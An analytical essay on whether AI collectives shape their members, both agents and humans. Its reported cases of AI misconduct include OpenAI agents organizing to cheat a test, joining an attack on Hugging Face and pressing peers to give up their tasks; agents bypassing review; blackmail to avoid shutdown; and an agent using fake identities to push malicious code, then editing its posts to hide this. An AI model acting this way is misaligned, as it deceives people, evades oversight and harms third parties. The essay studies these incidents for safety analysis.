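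A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of a large group currently use one name and 40% use another. Each agent remembers its last five partners and adopts whichever name most of them used. The chance that at least three of the five used the first name is 68%, so its share rises to 68%. Repeating the step raises the share to 81%, then 95%, then more than 99%. If agents ignored their partners, the share would stay at 60%.

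Ashery and colleagues also found that groups could come to favour a particular name even though agents choosing alone showed no preference. Once a group had settled on a name, a large enough minority that always used a different one could make everyone switch.

Several differences between the naming game and Moltbook could explain why one group converged and the other did not.

| | Naming game | Moltbook |
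|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a partner's choice | Post about anything |
| Benefit of conforming | Points | None that the agent needs |
| Feedback | Immediate, after every choice | Votes on whole posts, which the agent may not use |
| Memory | The prompt includes recent rounds | Depends on what each agent stores and rereads |
| Measure | Whether the names match | Similarity of subject and wording |

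The task and feedback probably matter most. An agent in the naming game loses points whenever it fails to conform, while an agent on Moltbook can ignore the others without penalty. Memory alone seems a weaker explanation because Moltbook agents can store information between sessions, although they would still have to save the right information and act on it. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

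The naming game also shows only partial socialization. The agents learned which name to expect from others, much as culture in Kets's model changes what colleagues expect of one another, but their goal remained to score points. If their memories were erased, they would have to find a convention again.

### Retraining a model

Retraining changes a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, so the effects carry over into conversations that don't include the training examples. Malenfant trained small models on examples of good play, and SmolLM3-3B's team success rate rose from 0.9% to 64.7%. Qwen3-0.6B learned to look in about three quarters of cases but hardly ever passed on useful warnings, so its team still almost always failed. These models may have learned a procedure without coming to care about their partners.

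Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that training can also pass on preferences through data that seem unrelated to them. They told a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

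Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. In another experiment, the first model (the teacher) had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output before training the second model (the student) on it. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with under 1% for a student whose teacher was not misaligned.

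The explanation lies in the parameters that teacher and student have in common. Let *p* be the parameters of the original model, and suppose that the teacher's special training changed them slightly to *p* + *d*. For a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the original by about *J*·*d*, where *J* describes how the output responds to each parameter. A student that also starts at *p* and takes one small training step towards copying the teacher changes its parameters in proportion to *J*ᵀ·*J*·*d*. How far this step moves it in the direction *d* depends on

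*d*·(*J*ᵀ·*J*·*d*) = |*J*·*d*|²,

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore never moves the student directly away from the teacher's other traits, and usually moves it towards them. A student that starts with different parameters has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the experiments, the traits generally did not pass between models built from different starting points. They also did not pass when the number lists merely appeared in the student's prompt.

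Simon Schrodi and colleagues reproduced the effect in other models in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025). They traced most of it to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Leaving these places out of training mostly prevented the transfer, and rewording the prompts that produced the data often did too. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way for a collective to shape its members. It is more of a hazard for a collective of copies that learn from one another's work, since one faulty copy could affect the others without writing anything suspicious.

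People did the retraining in all these experiments. In a study from August 2026, AI did more of the work. Automated researchers (language-model agents that plan and run experiments) worked under human direction to correct alignment failures in other models, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developers intended. The study is evidence that AI agents can shape the values of other AI systems, which supports the premise that a collective would have the means to do so. But because people directed the work, it is not evidence that such agents would decide to reshape other models for their own purposes.

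Automated researchers could also be targets of influence. An agent that a colleague can talk into abandoning its method might also accept a colleague's mistaken view of which behavior needs correcting. Smith and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility is a reason for people to check what a team of automated researchers is trying to fix, as well as whether its methods work.

### Which means work on which agents

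The methods differ in what they change and in how easily someone could reverse the change.

| Means | Agents on which it has worked | What it changed | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points stated in a prompt | Some leading models with a score to pursue | Choice between two actions | A new prompt |
| A share of the proceeds | A simple learning program, and language models roughly | Choice of model and effort | New terms |
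| Persuasion under instruction | About half the tested pairs of research agents | What the peer worked on | Possibly new evidence, though nobody tested this |
| Feedback from matching peers | Groups of agents playing a naming game | A common convention | Loss of memory, or a determined minority |
| Contact with peers alone | None on Moltbook | Little that the researchers could detect | – |
| Retraining | Models whose parameters the trainer controls | Behavior in new conversations | More training |

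Of these methods, only retraining has been shown to change preferences in a way that lasts after the prompt is removed, so a collective of copies under one developer has the strongest means of shaping its members' values. A collective of agents from competing companies has only pay and persuasion, and the evidence so far suggests that either would change an agent's behavior more readily than its values.

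## AI collectives that organized and pressed their own members

In July 2026, a large group of agents at OpenAI began to organize and press one another without being told to, unlike in the persuasion experiments, where researchers told one agent to steer another. The group's main aim was to cheat on a test, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as part of that effort.

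*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an outside account of how the agents dealt with one another. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

### How the agents organized

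OpenAI gave each agent its own cybersecurity task and score and a limited budget, and meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

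Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. An agent with an impossible task could still pass if any agent found a way to cheat that worked on every task. The agents therefore shared a goal, although each had its own score.

The agent that started the board soon handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and far more budget left. METR calls this agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. It split the work into projects and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed part of it on. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Nobody at OpenAI had put it in charge, so its assignments had only the authority that other agents gave them. Other agents did most of the coordinating when the attack on Hugging Face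 began.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could be the "owner" of a file or project, call a HOLD to stop others from changing something, or VETO a proposed step. In one team, only the owner of a particular file was supposed to write to it. When the file disappeared and the owner did not reply, a teammate had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no veto came. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

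Other agents followed the rules less carefully. One gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when nobody answered. A different agent complained that many agents were ignoring a HOLD. In the cases METR describes, agents who broke a rule received complaints but no penalties.

Some conventions spread by imitation. One agent created a mailbox so that replies would not get lost among thousands of entries. Within hours other agents had made mailboxes too, and one wrote in its reasoning that it was copying the new convention. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. A later group of agents found the board and did the same.

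This is closer to human socialization than anything researchers detected on Moltbook, where agents' posts did not become more alike. A mailbox or a signature is useful only if others recognize it, so agents on the board gained by conforming, as agents in the naming game did. An agent could follow these conventions without wanting anything new.

### Pressing members to take risks

Some of the group's experiments could make the agent that ran them fail its own task, for example by crashing the agent or requiring it to submit its work early. PHASEONE[big] appointed several long-running agents as recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run such experiments.

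One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that there was "NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". "Oracle" probably means the information the experiment would produce. METR pieced the quoted message together from two fragments and is not certain they belong together. The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, then decided that the sacrifice was rational. METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

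Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its own task, and an experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chance of each of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point. On average, the others would gain three passes and the agent would lose 0.02. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse, but one that values another's success at even 1% as much as its own should accept, since 0.01 × 3 is more than 0.02. If its own chance were 50%, it would have to value others' success about 17% as much as its own. The recruiters approached agents with little chance of passing, who needed only very slight concern for others to accept.

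Recruits often thought they had little to lose, because they assumed something they had already done would disqualify them. METR believes the recruits misunderstood how OpenAI scored the tasks, so some may have given up a passing mark for nothing.

Recruiters sometimes pressed agents that had more at stake. One agent still had a very large budget and worried that it would lose its chance if it stopped early. Others told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it agreed. Another agent volunteered for a test that might crash it and promised to report back. It never did. Its record ends just after the test, and other agents warned everybody not to repeat the test.

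Agents could also decline to take risks for the group. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment planned to run an ambitious version itself, but dropped the plan minutes before submitting its work because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed what the others would learn.

The recruiters offered no rewards and, at least in the published cases, made no threats. In the notation *v*(*a*) + *r*(*a*), they left *r*(*a*) unchanged and told the recruit that, by its own standards, the action was worth more than it had thought. They persuaded by offering reasons, with some pressure to keep a promise, and appealed to a concern for other agents that the recruits seem to have had already.

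### How far to trust the account

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. These AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages of reports and made errors that the human researchers took some time to notice. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and METR warns that they may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. METR cannot rule out that the analysts misled it on purpose, because copies of the same model had taken part in the incident.

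The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from counting entries in a copy of the board. Statements about why agents acted are less reliable because they depend mostly on interpretations by AI analysts, which people could check only in part. The records contain a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board between July 7 and July 13. Agents remained active after that, but the investigation did not cover later events. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published text, but METR states that, apart from cases it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

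### Why the agents went along

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused because it considered the attack malicious. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

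One explanation is that the collective deliberately shaped its members. The recruiting supports this, because PHASEONE[big] assigned agents to change other agents' minds, and these recruiters looked for the ones easiest to persuade. But unlike List and Pettit's group agents, the 1,200 agents had no procedure for settling what they jointly believed or wanted. The effort came from a few coordinators, and PHASEONE[big] was also trying to rescue its own score. Its role was closer to that of a principal directing its agents than that of a collective shaping its members.

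The agents may also have treated messages from their peers as instructions. Developers train language models to do what they are told, and one recruit reasoned that "We should obey collective". This can't be the whole story, since agents also bargained and declined. METR had its AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found interest in how OpenAI scored the tasks in 97 cases, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. (An agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully.)

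Training to collaborate may have contributed. A researcher noted that the agents had learned to work with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate how. METR did notice that agents rarely tried to free ride. They posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, whereas the team members in Holmstrom's model would have held back effort.

Finally, copies of one model tend to reason alike. If a single agent would join the attack nine times out of ten after reading certain news, then about nine in ten copies will join after reading it, even if none of them cares what the others are doing. The timing fits this explanation, because participation rose rapidly from about 20% once one agent reported a breakthrough. But similar reasoning alone doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chances. To do that, they also had to give some weight to the others' success or the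 coordinators' wishes.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving copies the same news without any messages from peers, or by presenting the same request as coming from a peer, a user or a stranger. METR could not do this because OpenAI had restricted access to the research model.

### Helping without being asked

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), a controlled study, supports the idea that agents were ready to help before anybody pressed them. The study gave pairs of agents separate tasks in a shared collection of files. For example, Alice might need a change in a settings file that belongs to Bob. The rules require her to ask a reviewer, who checks that the change won't hurt anyone else, but the reviewer then becomes unavailable. Bob has permission to edit his own file, so he can make the change for Alice and bypass the review.

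The researchers called such an action a favour. They did not tell Bob to help, and the two agents did not share a reward. Bob could not expect anything in return, because within each run only Alice's tasks depended on Bob's files.

Four models from different developers nevertheless did favours. In FavorBench, a set of small artificial projects, each run included ten tasks without a reviewer, and the models did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs. In a second set, adapted from real software projects, they did so in 95% of runs. About half the favours in FavorBench answered a direct request. In the other half, the owner acted on a request that its peer had sent only to the reviewer. The models explicitly refused in only 1.4% of tasks.

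Choudhury and colleagues then varied the conditions for one model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs in each.

| Condition | Share of tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 86% |
| Agents must send requests only to the reviewer | 61% |
| No shared channel for messages | 20% |
| Agents must edit only what their own task needs | 0% |
| Owner has 8 turns instead of 15 | 43% |
| Owner has 4 turns | 0% |
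| Owner has 4 turns and an instruction to help if possible | 87% |

Owners still answered requests they could see when agents were told where to send them, but stopped when agents were told to keep to their own tasks. Owners also helped less often when they had fewer turns for their own work. In Malenfant's game, Fable likewise looked up the unsafe option less often when it had to give up more to look.

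In July, by contrast, recruiters sought out agents with little budget left. The two findings are compatible because an owner with four turns left could still complete its own task, and helping might have made it fail, while the recruits mostly thought they had already failed. One would expect both results from agents that care about their peers but care more about their own tasks.

The study shows that agents from several developers help peers without a coordinator, a recruiter or a common score. A collective of such agents has less need to shape its members, because they already have some concern for one another. But the study involved only two agents at a time, and a favour usually took the helper a few turns, so it can't show how readily agents would give up a whole task.

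That concern did not reliably extend to anyone outside the pair. In some of the FavorBench tasks, the obvious way to help would break a service belonging to an absent team, though a safe way was available. On these tasks, 43.7% of favours caused such damage. The rate was between 0 and 1.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 but reached 75.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in one version. Bob's favours resemble the leniency of Tirole's engineer towards the worker, but Bob does them without a bribe. If a principal relies on members' goodwill towards one another, that goodwill may therefore lead them to get around the principal's checks.

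### Leaving out the agents that refuse

Agents can also stop dealing with a member that doesn't cooperate, as happened in an experiment in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The experiment compared a single agent with a team of agents built on the same model.

The comparison used 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. In ten, a consultancy of agents wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had acted against, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a system to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

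With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. AI graders scored the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 against principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals usually got very high ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also judged the single agents' work more ethical.

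In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It earned most from poorer customers and some minority communities who refinanced often and paid late fees. In one example, a single agent refused to target these borrowers and proposed fairer loans instead. A team of agents wrote a plan to find them by postal code and paperwork to defend the bank against regulators.

Some agents in the consultancies objected or refused. The others stopped emailing them and sent their contributions to colleagues who were taking part, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to receive objections.

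The rule a team uses to combine its members' decisions can greatly change how often it refuses a job, even when the members' values stay the same. Suppose each of five agents independently has a 40% chance of refusing. If any one of them can block the job, the team refuses 92% of the time. If the willing members can always carry on without the others, the team refuses only when all five do, which happens about 1% of the time.

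This is exclusion, a form of selection. The refusing agents did not come to accept the plan, and Shen and colleagues report no attempt to persuade them. The exclusion also does not look like an attempt to change their incentives. A threat of exclusion can work as a penalty if a member knows about it and wants to stay, but these agents seem to have received no warning. The other agents may just have stopped writing to those that contributed nothing. The finding comes from reading transcripts, without a count of how often this happened.

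Exclusion also explains only part of the gap. Agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, often did not consider ethics at all, and agents that noticed a problem tended to add a caution to a colleague's idea rather than reject it. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the system would limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked misinformation higher. Of the top 50 articles, 44 contained misinformation, compared with 10 for a single agent. The two agents had failed to compare their work, and neither was trying to influence the other.

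The result depended on the model and the task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mostly showed no gap, because single agents scored poorly too.

### Whether the cases fit the argument

The argument for convergence requires a common goal, members who could depart from it, and an effort to make them conform. The three cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

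| Case | Common goal | Conflict with members' own goals | Attempt to shape members |
|---|---|---|---|
| July incident | Yes, a way for all to get passing marks | Yes, when an experiment put a member's own task at risk | Persuasion and pressure, but no payment and no sign of lasting changes in values |
| AI organizations | Yes, set by the researchers | Yes, when a member objected to the plan | None reported, since the others left objectors out |
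| Favours between agents | No | Slight, since helping used up turns | None |

The July incident comes closest. OpenAI had not assigned the goal of cheating, so in that sense it was the agents' own, and the coordinators noticed that members' concern for their own tasks hindered it. They responded by sending messages, as the argument predicts for agents that can't edit or delete one another. This is evidence that a group of AI agents can begin to manage its members without being told to, though it comes from one incident at one company, mostly among copies of one model.

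It is also weak evidence about values. A recruiter can win over an agent by telling it that it has nothing to lose, without changing what the agent cares about. One way to detect such a change would be to check whether recruits behaved differently in later tasks, but most of the experiments they volunteered for risked ending their runs, so many would have had no later tasks.

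## Shaping the humans inside an AI collective

The agents in the July incident could only send one another messages. A collective with human members can argue with them, pay them and set their hours, but it can't reset them as it could a component. How much it would gain by shaping a person depends on what it needs from her.

| Role | What the collective needs from her | Gain from changing her incentives | Gain from changing her values |
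|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Labour that software can't yet do | More work, or cheaper work | Care in jobs that nobody can check |
| User | Custom, data and good ratings | Longer use and higher spending | Trust that survives a bad answer |
| Manager or owner | Money, permission and continued operation | Approval of a particular plan | A belief that the system's goal is hers too |
| Outsider with a veto | Consent | A quicker yes | A lasting readiness to say yes |

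An outsider with a veto might be a regulator, a landlord or a programmer who decides which code a shared project accepts. One person can hold several roles, as when a shop assistant owns shares in the company.

### Workers whose boss is software

Companies used software to manage people long before language models could hold a conversation. In algorithmic management, software sets schedules, ratings or pay, usually by rules that human managers chose. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark (2016) studied this at Uber through interviews with drivers and posts on drivers' online forums. The app raised fares where demand was high and could shut out drivers whose average rating fell too low. It also asked drivers to accept rides without telling them where the passenger was going. The fares and ratings changed drivers' incentives, while hiding the destination only kept drivers from turning down rides that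 would lose them money.

Monitoring software can change how staff behave even if no one is replaced. *Cleaning House* (2015), by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, examined 392 restaurants that had installed software to flag likely theft by waiters. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the stolen money could explain. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently.

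For *A Numbers Game* (2020), Aruna Ranganathan and Alan Benson studied an Indian garment factory that had introduced electronic tags to count each worker's output. People sewing simple garments became more productive, but people sewing complicated ones became less productive. Ranganathan and Benson think the count motivated workers only when it captured what they were doing.

None of these studies measured what workers valued, but they suggest that software can do much of what the Forest Service's inspectors did, and probably more cheaply. An AI collective would therefore have little reason to try to shape its workers' values where their work leaves good records.

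### An AI agent with a staff

In the cases so far, people decided what the software should reward. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, has handed an agent more of the manager's job. Ryan reports in the trade publication RetailWire that the company gave the agent, called Luna, $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set prices and hired staff, whom it watches through the shop's security cameras.

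Luna told job applicants that it was an AI when they asked, but did not always volunteer this, according to a company statement that Good Morning America quoted. The two full-time workers at Luna's shop are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so Luna could not have cut their wages to raise its profit. At a café that Andon Labs also runs, an agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026).

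In *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website, Luna claimed to have approved changes to employees' schedules without asking a human first. It added that it could technically fire someone but would try to work with them before doing so. A language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, as the first dismissal shows.

The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the firing as the first known case of an AI manager dismissing someone. The entry's AI-written summary leaves out the role people played. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* gives the company's account, in which the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts despite repeated warnings and extra training. Andon Labs asked Luna, the AI manager, to compare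 the attendance record with the shop's policies. Luna suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Luna at first favoured the milder method, and its human principals steered it towards selection. This is a single case, and Luna might have reached the same conclusion alone if the lateness had continued. Still, it shows an AI agent taking part in the ordinary sequence of human management, from warnings and training to dismissal.

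### How well AI persuades people

An AI system may be able to change a person's mind even if it can't set her pay. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI persuaders with skilled people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

Each participant rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade her, and then rated her agreement again. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted agreement on average, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

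| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

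The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

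The effect extended to donations. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

Most of the change faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore better suited to getting one decision than to building lasting loyalty. But people who work with an AI system may talk to it every day, and the experiment did not test whether months of such conversations add up. The participants were also paid volunteers dealing with strangers, and the researchers had told the AI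 to persuade them.

### Users, managers and the power to switch a system off

The companies that run chatbots already have a reason to influence users, since longer use can bring in more money. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with something like an appeal to guilt or a hint of news the user would miss. In experiments, such replies made people up to 14 times as engaged after saying goodbye. The study can't show whether anyone designed the chatbots to do this or whether they learned it from data on what keeps people talking.

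Managers matter to an AI system because they can stop it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested how models might deal with such a manager. They gave each model access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Blackmail changes the executive's incentives but not his values. The researchers deliberately left few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in real work, where it could usually argue its case instead.

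An AI could persuade a manager without threatening her or even disagreeing with her. Some bosses already ask AI for advice on major personnel decisions, as Gilman (2025) reported in *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire you*. An assistant that always sounds confident and usually agrees with its manager may win her trust the way Prendergast's analyst earned his bonus, and she may then stop checking the decisions that matter most.

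### Pressing an outsider for consent

In July 2026 an AI agent pressed a real person for approval without being told to. This happened while AISI was testing whether models could break into simulated computer networks, and it was separate from the incident at OpenAI. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the open internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

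In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to solve its task by getting malicious code into a public software project. Such projects have maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, submitted its code, and invented several online identities to press one of them to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

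Several identities can be more persuasive than one because people treat them as independent witnesses. Suppose a maintainer thinks a piece of code has a 50% chance of being safe, and each independent endorsement doubles the odds that it is. Three endorsements raise the probability to 89%. If one agent wrote all three, and would have written them whatever the code did, the probability should stay at 50%. A sect that hides true but unfavorable reports about its founder exploits the same mistake, though the agent did so by adding false reports.

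AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had also set up some runs wrongly, which led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but agents misbehaved in some correctly set-up runs too. The technical report that Willison quotes acknowledges that it is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident therefore can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use, but it does show that an agent with a goal may treat a person's consent as another obstacle. The argument for convergence depends on this possibility, which most of the earlier experiments could not test.

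The agent needed the maintainer's approval only once. The maintainer's values didn't otherwise matter to it, and it did not try to win a lasting ally. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists responded by warning against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. If pressure works on one reviewer in ten, it works on both of two independent reviewers only once in a hundred. That protection is lost if the second reviewer approves whatever the first one approved.

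### When institutions stop needing people

Persuading a person at least implies that the system needs something from them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's contracts, the principal has to offer a member enough to take the job, but this protects the member only while the principal wants the job filled by somebody.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this point to whole societies. People influence economies, states and cultures openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions can't run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People could lose this influence without any AI system seeking power. If AI systems do most of the work, people lose wages and, with them, much of their influence as customers. Firms or states that keep humans in charge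 may also lose to rivals that don't.

A government's interest in schooling illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a year of school costs the government $10,000 per pupil and raises her lifetime earnings by $40,000. At a 30% tax rate, the government gets back $12,000, so it would pay for the schooling even if it cared only about revenue. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $10,000, the government gets back only $3,000 and has no financial reason to keep paying.

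Soldiers and officials can also check a state by refusing orders, but a state with automated police would depend less on their cooperation. Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its followers eventually had none left to spread it. AI systems might keep spreading such an ideology without human believers. One institution also can't easily make up for another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes.

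Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as a historical parallel. These states live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. The evidence on them is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not lead to dictatorship. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use that governments would pass before they lose interest in their citizens, overstates the parallel. It claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but both governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services for citizens. Those citizens have little political power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

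Kulveit and colleagues also cite Paglayan's work as evidence that states educated people because they depended on them. Her findings suggest that governments needed people not to rebel, and expanded schools after civil wars because they feared another rebellion. A state that no longer needs workers would therefore still have a reason to indoctrinate its people as long as it feared they might rebel.

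### Replies to the argument

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in this scenario hardly react to what is happening to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of influence, but little that slows it down. In 1811–12 the Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in protest, and Hollywood writers have since gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects the skilled professionals now at risk to organize better than the weavers could. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate work and technology so differently.

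Resistance makes a smooth, universal decline less likely, but the examples don't show that it would succeed. The Luddites failed to stop the looms, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Jedlička makes a better point about those who gain, imagining a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on AI companies and who defend those companies politically. An AI collective could gain such allies without persuading anyone, since people who earn their living from an institution often come to identify with it.

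*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that handing decisions to AI systems could be good for people if those systems reliably served human interests, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. It also suggests dealing with problems as they emerge. It guesses that these risks are a tenth as likely as a small group seizing extreme power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though nobody has data that could settle the ratio.

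Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Even if every AI system does what its user asks, competition could push all the users towards an outcome none of them wants. Two countries with perfectly obedient AI generals might still have an arms race. Waiting for problems to appear is reasonable if people keep their votes, their savings and their ability to strike long enough to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues predict that people would be losing these.

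### Whom to persuade and whom to replace

A collective that compared costs might persuade some people and replace others. Suppose a warehouse worker costs $40,000 a year and software could do his job for $15,000. Persuading him to accept 5% less pay would save $2,000, while replacing him would save $25,000. Suppose also that a planning officer must approve a data centre worth $10 million to its owners. Persuasion that raised the chance of approval by 1 percentage point would be worth $100,000 to them, and they can't replace her with software because the law gives the decision to her.

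Companies also have less reason to teach workers to care about results when they expect to automate the job. In the earlier example, training paid for itself only if the worker stayed for more than five periods. A company that plans to automate the job in three would lose money on the training, even if the worker would have stayed for twenty.

The evidence so far fits this division loosely. The AISI agent put its effort into a maintainer whose approval it needed, while Andon Labs and its agent dismissed a worker whom training had failed to change. But the shop still needs someone to serve customers, so dismissing one worker left it relying on others. Displaced workers also keep their votes, and in large numbers they can decide whether a data centre gets built. A collective that saved money by dismissing workers might then have to win over those same people as citizens, or the politicians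 who represent them.

### What limits the shaping of people

Being able to leave is the simplest defence. A worker who can easily find another job doesn't have to put up with much pressure. This option protects people less when most employers in their trade use the same software, or when a lonely person has only a chatbot to talk to.

The law can require humans to make certain decisions. An EU directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a digital platform. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in seriously harmful ways. But requiring a human signature gives an AI collective a reason to persuade the person who signs. The requirement also does little to protect workers if that person approves two hundred dismissals a day on the software's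 advice.

To judge that advice, she could ask the worker for his side or consult an AI system from a competing supplier, though two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. The best checks don't depend on argument. During the AISI incident, a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it on an isolated system, where it could do no harm however convincing its sponsors sounded.

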